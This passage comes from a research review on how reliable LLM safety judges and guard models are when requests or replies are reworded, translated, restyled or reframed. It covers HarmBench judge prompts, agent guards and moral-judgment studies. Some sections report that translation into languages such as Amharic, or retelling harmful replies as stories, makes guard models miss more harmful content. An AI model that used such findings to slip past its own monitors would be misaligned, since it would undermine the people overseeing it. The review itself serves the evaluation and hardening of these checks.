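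The choice of prompt also affected how the chatbots ranked. DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places. Under one prompt, the judge flagged 8.3% of GLM-5's replies and 4.8% of Sonnet's. Under another, it flagged 15.0% and 16.8%. A benchmark that uses a single prompt would present one of these orders as a difference between the chatbots, without showing that the order depends on the prompt.

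In a second run, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 7.9%, but the higher rate may come entirely from the prompts. GLM-5 received only the third wordings, and Sonnet had flagged 17.0% of replies under those wordings when it was the only judge.

### The effect of copyright

The swing varied widely across HarmBench's categories. The last column of this table multiplies each category's swing by its share of the 400 requests, which gives the most the category can have contributed to the overall swing.

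| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Swing (points) | Largest possible contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
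| All | 400 | | | 12.6 |

The total of 12.6 points is an upper bound, because different categories may peak under different prompts. Copyright accounts for about 10 of those points. Among the other 300 requests, the harmful rate changed by at most about 3.5 points.

These shares are approximate because Zhang's figures aren't fully consistent. The category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, but the six chatbots' rates average 12.2%. The swings are more consistent. The harmful rate, averaged over the chatbots, moved by 11.9 points between the most lenient and the strictest prompt, just below the ceiling.

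The breakdown by category suggests that the sensitivity to wording comes mainly from copyright, which fits the shared definition badly, rather than from judgments of harm in general. A chatbot that prints a song's lyrics has arguably committed the infringement itself, and it is unclear whether lyrics count as "specific, actionable information" that enables infringement. Small cues in the prompt may therefore be enough to change a judge's verdict. Zhang also attributes the copyright result to replies whose harmfulness is open to interpretation. There is no breakdown by category for DeepSeek V3 alone, but copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could in principle account for nearly all of the headline figure of 24.2 points.

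The smaller swings still matter where harmful replies are rare. In the chemical and biological category, a swing of 4.3 points around an average of 5.5% means the strictest prompt probably flagged about twice as many replies as the most lenient one. The swing of zero for harassment doesn't show that the judge is consistent, because none of the valid verdicts in that category was "harmful" under any prompt. The chatbots probably refused or gave harmless replies, which left no borderline replies to test the judge on.

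Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt is right. If most people would call reproduced lyrics harmful, the strict prompts may be closest to human opinion and the lenient ones may miss violations. Zhang concludes only that benchmarks of this kind are under-specified, not that they are inaccurate.

### Equivalent safety policies

Zhang alone decided that the 12 prompts were equivalent. Annotators certified the policy rewrites of Weng and colleagues as equivalent, so those rewrites are better evidence about wording. For four small judges (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash), equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor. For three of the four, the most disruptive rewrite moved exceptions out of the individual rules into a separate section at the front. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips.

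The judges responded to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". At least for a change this large, that result is hard to reconcile with their summary that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs under an equivalent rewrite and on a clear case, meaning one whose two human labels agreed. Among the four small judges, between 18% and 43% of all flips were unreasonable. Wording may not have caused them, though. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, whose verdicts changed no more under equivalent rewrites than under plain reruns, so noise alone can produce a share of this size. If ambiguous cases are less stable than clear ones, the sample also overstates how often flips would happen in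 practice, because Weng and colleagues deliberately made half of the main sample ambiguous, while only about 10% of the benchmark is.

### Translating the text

Translation is a demanding test of wording because it replaces almost every word. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a credit card, and 56 requests involving violence, self-harm or crime. They translated the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu with Google Translate. They also had GPT-4o-mini write ten edited English versions of each advice reply.

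The table shows how consistent each judge's safety verdicts were across versions of the same reply. The percentage is the raw overlap between verdicts, and the second figure is Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Violence, six languages | Advice, six languages | Advice, edited English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7%, 0.80 | 87.3%, 0.46 | 77.9%, 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6%, 0.50 | 100%, undefined | 98.9%, 0.13 |
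| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8%, 0.76 | 80.0%, 0.58 | 84.8%, 0.65 |
| Command-A | 94.6%, 0.37 | 98.7%, 0.09 | 98.4%, 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4%, 0.79 | 98.1%, 0.51 | 97.5%, 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.5%, 0.75 | 98.8%, 0.29 | 98.2%, 0.63 |

Across languages, alpha is lower for advice than for violence with every judge that has both figures. For four of the six judges, however, the raw overlap is higher for advice. Command-A is the clearest example, with an overlap of 98.67% and an alpha of only 0.09. Alpha compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

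α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Command-A's observed disagreement was 1.33%, so an alpha of 0.09 implies that the disagreement expected by chance was about 1.46%. Chance disagreement is that low only when one label is very rare, in this case about 0.7% of the verdicts, or roughly 13 of the 1,800 (300 replies in six languages). The rare label is almost certainly "unsafe", because other judges called most of these replies safe.

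With so few "unsafe" verdicts, the overlap is high however they are distributed across replies. If all 13 were for different replies, the overlap would be 98.6% and alpha would be close to zero. If 12 of them were for the six versions of two replies, the overlap would be 99.9% and alpha about 0.92. Command-A's result is close to the first case. When it called a reply unsafe in one language, it gave the same verdict in another language only about 10% of the time.

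Most of Command-A's verdicts on advice therefore stayed the same after translation, but its warnings did not. A guardrail that used these verdicts would look very stable on average but be unreliable on the cases it is meant to catch. Thirteen verdicts are too few to measure that unreliability precisely, and part of it may be noise, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the judges at their default temperature and ran each prompt only once.

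The safety criterion helps explain why advice is difficult to judge. Its list of unsafe content includes "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". A strict reading makes almost every advice reply in the study unsafe, while a lenient one covers only bad advice. The criterion doesn't specify which reading is meant, much as Zhang's definition left the central question about copyright open. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged most of the replies and gave the strict reading as its reason, while the other judges passed most of them. Alpha between the six judges was −0.04 for the English advice replies, compared with 0.60 for violence.

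Another likely reason alphas were higher for violence than for advice is that GPT-4o-mini answered most of the violent requests with a refusal or a standard disclaimer, and refusals are easy to recognise in any language. The high alphas are therefore weak evidence of how consistently the same judges would assess detailed replies about violence.

A changed verdict can also be an improvement. In one case, GPT-4o-mini answered a request to assess a woman's creditworthiness with a single sentence predicting her credit score. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the English version safe and the Hindi version unsafe because it lacked a warning. A human annotator agreed that the Hindi version was unsafe.

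### Translating a request to an agent

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), who work at the company Kontext, tested judgments much closer to those a guardrail would make in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They had 19 models decide whether to block each of 1,220 recorded steps at which an AI agent was about to use a tool. They translated the user's request and left the rest of the record, including the agent's actions, unchanged. For comparison, they reworded the requests in English in six ways. They also made a placebo version that differed only in its spaces, and subtracted its rate of changed verdicts from the other rates.

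English rewording had little effect. None of the general models flipped more than 1.4 percentage points above the placebo. Four models built specifically to judge agents were somewhat more sensitive, and translation affected them about twice as much as rewording did:

| Guard model for agents | English rewording (points above placebo) | Translation (points above placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 7.7 |
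| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Safiron | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Among the nine models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the average effect of translation was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic, a language with much less training data. Translation led some medium-sized models to block more harmless steps. The share of attacks caught dropped significantly only in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For Nemotron Nano 9B, it fell by 7.4 percentage points when the request was in Amharic.

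The error rates of the largest general models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2) changed by about one point at most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also did so in all 3,660 comparisons where Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. It evidently judged these steps from the agent's record alone. Its stability therefore doesn't show that it understands a request equally well in Turkish and in English, and might not carry over to cases where the request determines whether an action is harmful.

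Some cases were far more extreme than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12% of one instruction's steps before the instruction was translated into Turkish and 92% after. The extra flips tended to occur where the agent's recorded reasoning repeated the request in English, so the guards may have reacted to the mismatch between the two languages. Translation might have a smaller effect if the agent reasoned in the user's language.

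### Paraphrase, style and layout

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrasing an English text can disrupt a model's safety verdicts as much as translating it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched on 77.9% of pairs of edited English versions, compared with 87.3% of pairs of translations. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched more often across edits than across translations, and for the other four judges the two raw rates differed by about a percentage point or less.

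This measures sensitivity to wording only if the edits kept the meaning. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini required the same facts and core assessment, but they also asked for changes in confidence and force. The "stronger endorsement" version had to be more assertive, with a clearer final verdict, and the "weaker" version had to hedge with phrases such as "may" and "based on limited info". Unlike the remark about the weather that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to a quarrel, a hedge in financial advice indicates how far to rely on the advice and may change what the reader does. A judge may therefore be right to consider the confident version less safe.

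Other edits raise similar doubts. The compressed version had to fit into one or two sentences, which could remove a warning, and the "implicit" version dropped the explicit evaluation. The instructions were also written as if every reply were a positive assessment of a candidate, so it isn't clear what a "stronger endorsement" of a rejected loan application would be. Only four of the ten edits plainly change just the wording (more formal, less formal, verdict first and verdict last), and only 6 of the 45 possible pairs of edited versions compare two of these four. Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled all the edits and did not have people check them thoroughly, so their figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone.

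In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot replies, half of which a majority of three people had labelled harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 99% to 100% of cases. The style made practically no difference to whether people judged a reply harmful.

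For some guard models it made a large difference. The table compares the original replies with the versions written as stories.

| Guard model | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Harmless replies flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
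| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the four models judged replies written as stories more leniently, missing more harmful ones and flagging fewer harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. The news style doubled the share of harmful replies that the HarmBench classifier missed, to 24%, but had little effect on the other models. Bullet lists slightly improved accuracy for all four.

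The sample contained only 50 harmful replies, so the largest increase, 24 points, represents 12 replies. The models are also old, and three of them have at most 9 billion parameters. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can change its verdict on cases people find clear, so an unclear definition can't explain all sensitivity to wording.

The results in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) are less settled. The paper uses a testing tool of the same name, from the research organisation RAND, to test how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick judge altered chatbot replies. Its scores are the share of verdicts that match an expected label, not flip rates, so consistent mistakes lower them too. The fairest baseline is the score on exact duplicates, which reflects the judges' ordinary errors and noise.

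| Change to the reply | HarmBench | FORTRESS (national security and public safety) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Meaning reversed, so the verdict should change | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Paraphrasing did not lower scores on HarmBench, but extra spaces, blank lines and indentation did. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the average score by 26 points, and layout had little effect. Each test used only about ten replies, so two or three replies could account for most of the gap on FORTRESS. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases and may have softened some dangerous passages, though reviewers judged the rewrites acceptable. Dev and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they don't establish whether layout or paraphrasing matters more.

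A guard model can give two wordings nearly the same average score and still score them very differently in a particular case. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the safety scores that Llama Guard 3 gave to different ways of refusing a request. On a scale from 0 to 1, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.98 and a longer refusal averaged 0.999. On at least one request, however, the scores for the two refusals differed by 0.96.

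### Which cases are sensitive to wording

Verdicts are most sensitive to wording where the definition of harm doesn't settle the case. Copyright under Zhang's definition is the clearest example, and advice in regulated fields is probably another. In Zhang's experiment, the harmful rate for copyright moved by almost 40 points even though the judge and the definition stayed the same. A more capable judge may not solve this problem, because the prompt lacks the information required to decide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a fairly strong model by the standards of these studies, but its instructions still didn't make clear how to judge song lyrics.

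Verdicts are usually much steadier when a reply is a refusal or has other easily recognised features and, at least for general models, when a request to an agent is reworded in ordinary English. Capable judges also seem to give consistent verdicts on rewordings that people have certified as equivalent, although Weng and colleagues tested only one large model this way, GPT-5.6-sol. The small guard models are less dependable, because a change of language or style can alter their verdicts even when the facts are the same and human readers have no difficulty with the case.

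The subject of a text therefore poorly predicts how stable the verdict will be. Cybercrime moved by only 3.5 points in Zhang's experiment, but that figure is an average over many replies that were probably plain refusals or obvious violations. A borderline reply about malware may be as sensitive to wording as one about copyright, and a category average would not show it.

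## Does the framing of a case change the verdict, and should it?

A paraphrase shouldn't change a judge's verdict, but a change of framing sometimes gives the judge good reason to change it. Framing is how an account presents its facts, including who tells the story, which outcome it stresses and how the teller describes their own behaviour. If a driver who dented a parked car adds "this keeps happening to me", the damage is the same, but the listener has learned something about the driver that may reasonably change the verdict.

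### Blame in everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 early-2025 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or that more information was needed.

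These are judgments of blame, which depends on intentions, excuses and remorse in a way that the probability of an injury does not. A careful driver who hits a child, for example, does terrible harm without being to blame. The flip rates therefore can't be applied directly to a harm estimator.

Three of the rewrites made surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Six added a persuasive sentence, and two retold the story from what the paper calls a different point of view. A verdict flipped if it differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

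| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive sentence | Changed point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| Average | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect on verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect as noise because these edits flipped fewer verdicts on average than the noise floor, but that floor is only about 5.5% on the pairwise measure. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was nearly twice its noise floor even without the pairwise correction. Some of the edits also weren't trivial, such as one that removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

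### The changed point of view

The 24.3% rate is weaker evidence than it looks that the narrator affects models' verdicts, because the experiment changed other things too. One rewrite told the story in the third person, about "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person of the original posts but removed all references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts even though the narrator stayed the same.

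The judge prompt had changed as well. For the original posts, it named the forum and used the forum's labels, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, it referred to an "ethical dilemma" and used labels such as "At_Fault". New labels alone can change a verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Naming the forum may also matter, because its verdicts usually favour the narrator and a model that recognises the forum may imitate them.

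The 6-percentage-point gap between the two rewrites is a better estimate of the narrator's effect than the full 24.3%, but it is still rough because the third-person version had its own set of labels.

The rewrites may also have changed more than intended. Two reviewers checked 100 of them and agreed that all preserved the core conflict. But one reviewer found unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other found them in 8, and they both flagged only one of the same rewrites. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter how much control or intent a person seems to have had.

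### Persuasive sentences

Persuasive sentences flipped fewer verdicts, but often pushed them in a consistent direction. Adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Narrators' claims to have done nothing wrong also tended to backfire, raising that share by 1.9 points.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva illustrate this with a man whose girlfriend of three years gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her into changing her mind. She is upset because she feels judged and fears she couldn't talk to him if she became anxious later. He ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

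The rewritten post replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and Qwen2.5-72B called him "judgmental and unsupportive". The paper reports 26 changed verdicts for this story, 24 of which went from clearing the narrator to blaming him.

The man treats his girlfriend the same way in both versions, but the first ending shows doubt and the second shows none. Someone judging his character might reasonably care about that. But the fault given in the models' explanations is the nudging, which was also in the version they had excused, so it can't be what changed the verdict. The new ending should make almost no difference to a judgment of harm, because the girlfriend's distress is the same.

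### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions while keeping the story the same. In one version, the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. This can change the verdict because a language model writes one word after another, so an explanation can influence only what follows it. Another version moved the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. The last version removed the instructions and the fixed answer options, leaving only the story.

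| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions or options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor of the four models, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when its instructions moved to the system prompt. So a model can give consistent answers under one prompt and still be very sensitive to a change in that prompt.

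Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions affect verdicts more than any change to the story, but the comparison is not quite fair. The figures for instructions come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were spread evenly over four kinds of blame. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of unstable stories, which raises both the flip rates and the noise. The paper gives no noise floor for this sample, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11% may be little more than noise.

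The 55% rate is especially uncertain because the models, given no fixed options, wrote ordinary advice that another model had to sort into the five verdicts. In a check on 59 responses, the sorting model matched one human rater 48% of the time and another 56%, while the two raters matched each other 68% of the time. The sorting model put too many responses in the category for advice without a verdict.

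The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a response blamed the narrator. Removing the options appears to have reversed that answer in roughly 18% of cases, based on the published counts for the larger sample, which also includes rewritten posts. Of these 875 reversals, 775 went from blaming the narrator to clearing them. Models tended to reassure the writer when they could respond freely, and much of their blame appeared only when the prompt asked for a verdict.

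### Reasoning models

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, which might help them focus on the story rather than the form of the instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four such models on the same sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, using three sets of instructions, all with the fixed options. The reasoning models still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

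The table compares them with ordinary models from the same developers. It shows how often two sets of instructions led to different verdicts, averaged over all pairs.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 22.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 29.2% | R1: 27.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B: 28.8% | QwQ-32B: 25.1% |
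| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 28.9% | o3-mini: 14.9% |

The Anthropic and DeepSeek comparisons are the cleanest because each pair shares an underlying model. In those pairs, reasoning lowered disagreement by only one or two percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model, o3-mini, did much better than GPT-4.1, but the two differ in more than reasoning. All these models are now old, so the results don't show how much reasoning helps current ones.

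Verdicts were less stable when models showed signs of careful thought. A model's verdicts agreed 38% of the time when it re-examined its conclusion under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76% when it did so under none of them. Difficult stories probably cause both the re-examination and the disagreement, so these figures don't show that checking makes a judge less reliable.

### Ambiguous cases

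Verdicts flipped most often when the original found no one at fault (54.0%) or everyone at fault (50.6%). The rate was 29.8% when the original blamed the narrator and 8.9% when it blamed the other person. These rates are too high to fit the overall flip rate of 12.4% for rewritten stories, since they imply an average of at least 18%. The paper also gives a different rate for no-fault verdicts, 30.2%, so the order of the categories is more reliable than the exact figures.

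Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured ambiguity more directly by running 200 original stories 15 times each. They summarised the spread of the verdicts with normalized entropy:

NE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of runs that gave each of the five verdicts, and a verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. NE is 0 if all 15 runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. If ten runs blame the narrator and five blame no one, NE is about 0.4.

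The abstract reports that self-consistency predicts flips with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, but the body of the paper describes no analysis with these results. It reports correlations between entropy and the flip rate that range from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. This analysis measured entropy on 14 of the runs and used the remaining run as the baseline for flips. Using the same runs for both could inflate the correlation, which may explain the abstract's higher figures. The lower range is more reliable, and it implies that entropy explains at most about a quarter of the variation in flip rates.

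Even this correlation partly reflects noise. At an entropy of 0.4, the fitted flip rates were between 35% and 55%. But if a story's verdicts split ten to five, two runs of the unaltered story would disagree about 44% of the time, so noise alone could account for most of those flips. At an entropy of 0.05, noise would change only about 3% of verdicts, but the fitted flip rates were 15% to 25%. The effect of the rewriting is therefore clearest for stories on which the judge's verdicts seemed most consistent.

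A model can give the same verdict in every run even if it favours that verdict only narrowly. Repeated runs therefore detect only some close calls, and a developer can't assume that a verdict that stays the same across runs will also stay the same under a new framing.

### Context that also sways people

If the same framing also changes people's verdicts, a change in a model's verdict looks less like a malfunction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested this with 302 dilemmas in which a person must decide whether to break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill its leader.

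Sauter and Schirmer changed the context in three ways. The first was to state the benefit of breaking the rule, with phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life". The second was to describe the victims' suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams". The third was to make the victims close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family". They mention that people also respond to whether someone causes harm with their own hands or from a distance, but they did not test this.

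Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with different question formats and option orders, so the effects of noise and layout largely averaged out. Nearly all models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift didn't depend on how strictly a model followed rules in the original dilemmas. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama tended to shift more.

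For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. Their answers shifted in the same direction by similar amounts: 12.2 points for a close relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for a stated benefit. Most models showed the opposite pattern, responding most strongly to the stated benefit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suffering and relationships.

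Models and people did not clearly shift on the same dilemmas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rank correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.40 for a stated benefit, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for relationships. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance. Only 3 of the 18 correlations Sauter and Schirmer list, three for each of six models, reach that level. The survey is too small to show whether models respond to context the way people do.

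Sauter and Schirmer also didn't test morally irrelevant additions, such as a sentence about the weather, so some of the shift could come from adding text of any kind. Random disturbances would be unlikely to push nearly every model in the same direction, though. The models were also choosing what to do, not estimating how much harm would follow. A model might choose to save its family even if that did more harm to others, and still estimate that harm correctly.

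### The preference for inaction

Many people judge harm caused by an action more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger form of it in language models. They compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the dilemmas where the best overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people did.

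A second experiment, with 474 people, found another bias. Most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was put the other way round. For example, a model that answers "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?" gives contradictory advice. Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

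Training models to be chatbots may cause these biases. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the version without chatbot training and the one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The evidence comes from one family of models, and other developers train their chatbots differently.

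In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the model must say whether the driver should have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second, so a model that judges only by the outcome should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

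| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Random errors should produce action in both versions about as often as inaction in both, so they can't explain the results for the first three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action, so a preference for inaction isn't universal. Llama 3.1 70B was much more consistent than the smaller Llama model, and larger Gemma and Qwen models also did better than smaller ones.

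The design can't fully separate omission bias from the bias towards "no", because inaction is always the "no" answer. A model with no preference for inaction but a strong habit of answering "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help, because "yes" would mean inaction.

The rates are also high partly because of how Lee, Song and colleagues chose the dilemmas. They asked a model to answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas where these philosophers favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models chose inaction in both versions of 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 17% of a random sample of all the valid ones.

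### When framing counts as evidence

A judge that ignored framing entirely would throw away information. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a remark should matter:

new odds = old odds × (how often guilty narrators make the remark / how often innocent ones do)

Weak evidence can justify changing a verdict in a close case but not in a clear one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a narrator is at fault, or odds of 3 to 7. The narrator then says, "I did nothing wrong." If guilty narrators say this 1.5 times as often as innocent ones, the odds become 4.5 to 7, or 39%. To reach 50%, the remark would have to be 2.3 times as common among the guilty. If the judge had started at 10%, it would have to be nine times as common.

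The remark is also evidence only if guilty and innocent people make it at different rates. That may be true on a forum where people write sincerely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva inserted the sentences themselves, but the judges didn't know this and could reasonably treat them as the narrator's own. But when writers are trying to influence the judge, the guilty and the innocent will both use whatever remarks help, so those remarks should count for little.

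The following table applies this reasoning to the Reddit experiment. The last two columns are this report's arguments about whether each change could reasonably alter a verdict, not results from the paper.

| Change | Verdicts flipped | Reason to change a judgment of blame? | Reason to change a judgment of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | No, if the detail is irrelevant | No, if the detail is irrelevant |
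| "This isn't the first time", about either person | 10.6% to 12.1% | Yes | Yes, when predicting future harm |
| Other people's opinions | 9.1% to 11.6% | Some | Little |
| Narrator's view of their own conduct | 10.5% to 11.0% | Some | Almost none |
| First-person version with new labels | 21.3% | Only if the labels ask a different question | No |
| Third-person version with new labels | 27.3% | Some | Some, if the account seems more reliable |
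| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | No | No |
| Instructions in system prompt | 22.5% | No | No |
| No instructions or options | 55.0% | The model is no longer asked for a verdict | Not applicable |

The argument from evidence works best for statements about past behaviour, which are claims of fact. It fails for the instructions, because moving them into the system prompt adds no information about the people in the story. Asking for the explanation first adds no evidence either. It may improve the verdict by giving the model more room to think, but that would mean the model judged the same evidence less well without that room.

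A change of narrator is the hardest case. A first-person narrator has an interest in the verdict, so a careful judge should allow for omissions and excuses. When an impartial narrator tells the same story, the judge has less reason for suspicion and should, if anything, clear the main person more often. Across the two point-of-view rewrites, however, 1,852 verdicts flipped from clearing that person to blaming them, and 1,254 flipped the other way. This fits a tendency to side with whoever is asking better than it fits a correction for self-interest, but the evidence is weak because the counts combine the third-person version with one that kept the original narrator.

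The results on context and inaction should also be interpreted differently for estimates of harm than for moral choices. Someone may reasonably accept a greater risk to save their own child than to save a stranger, but the relationship doesn't change how likely the hostages are to die. Sauter and Schirmer designed their variations to leave the physical consequences unchanged, so an estimate of harm should barely change under any of them. None of these studies measured models' estimates of harm before and after such a variation.

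A preference for inaction is defensible as a moral view. Many people think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and stopping the friend in the deer example would also mean overruling someone else's decision. But the deer's suffering depends only on whether it dies quickly, and a harm estimator should give the same answer whichever choice requires the driver to act. The bias towards "no" has no such moral defence, because it changes the advice when only the form of the question has changed.

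## Are related cases judged consistently with one another?

A reworded question should get the same answer as the original, but related questions can have different answers that still constrain each other. If a model gives a 10% chance that an action will injure someone, it should give a 90% chance that the action will injure no one. If it gives 70% instead, a tester can spot the conflict without knowing whether the action injured anyone.

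| Relation | What consistency requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | "Someone will be hurt" and "no one will be hurt" |
| One statement implies another | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | "The dam will burst tonight" and "the dam will burst this week" |
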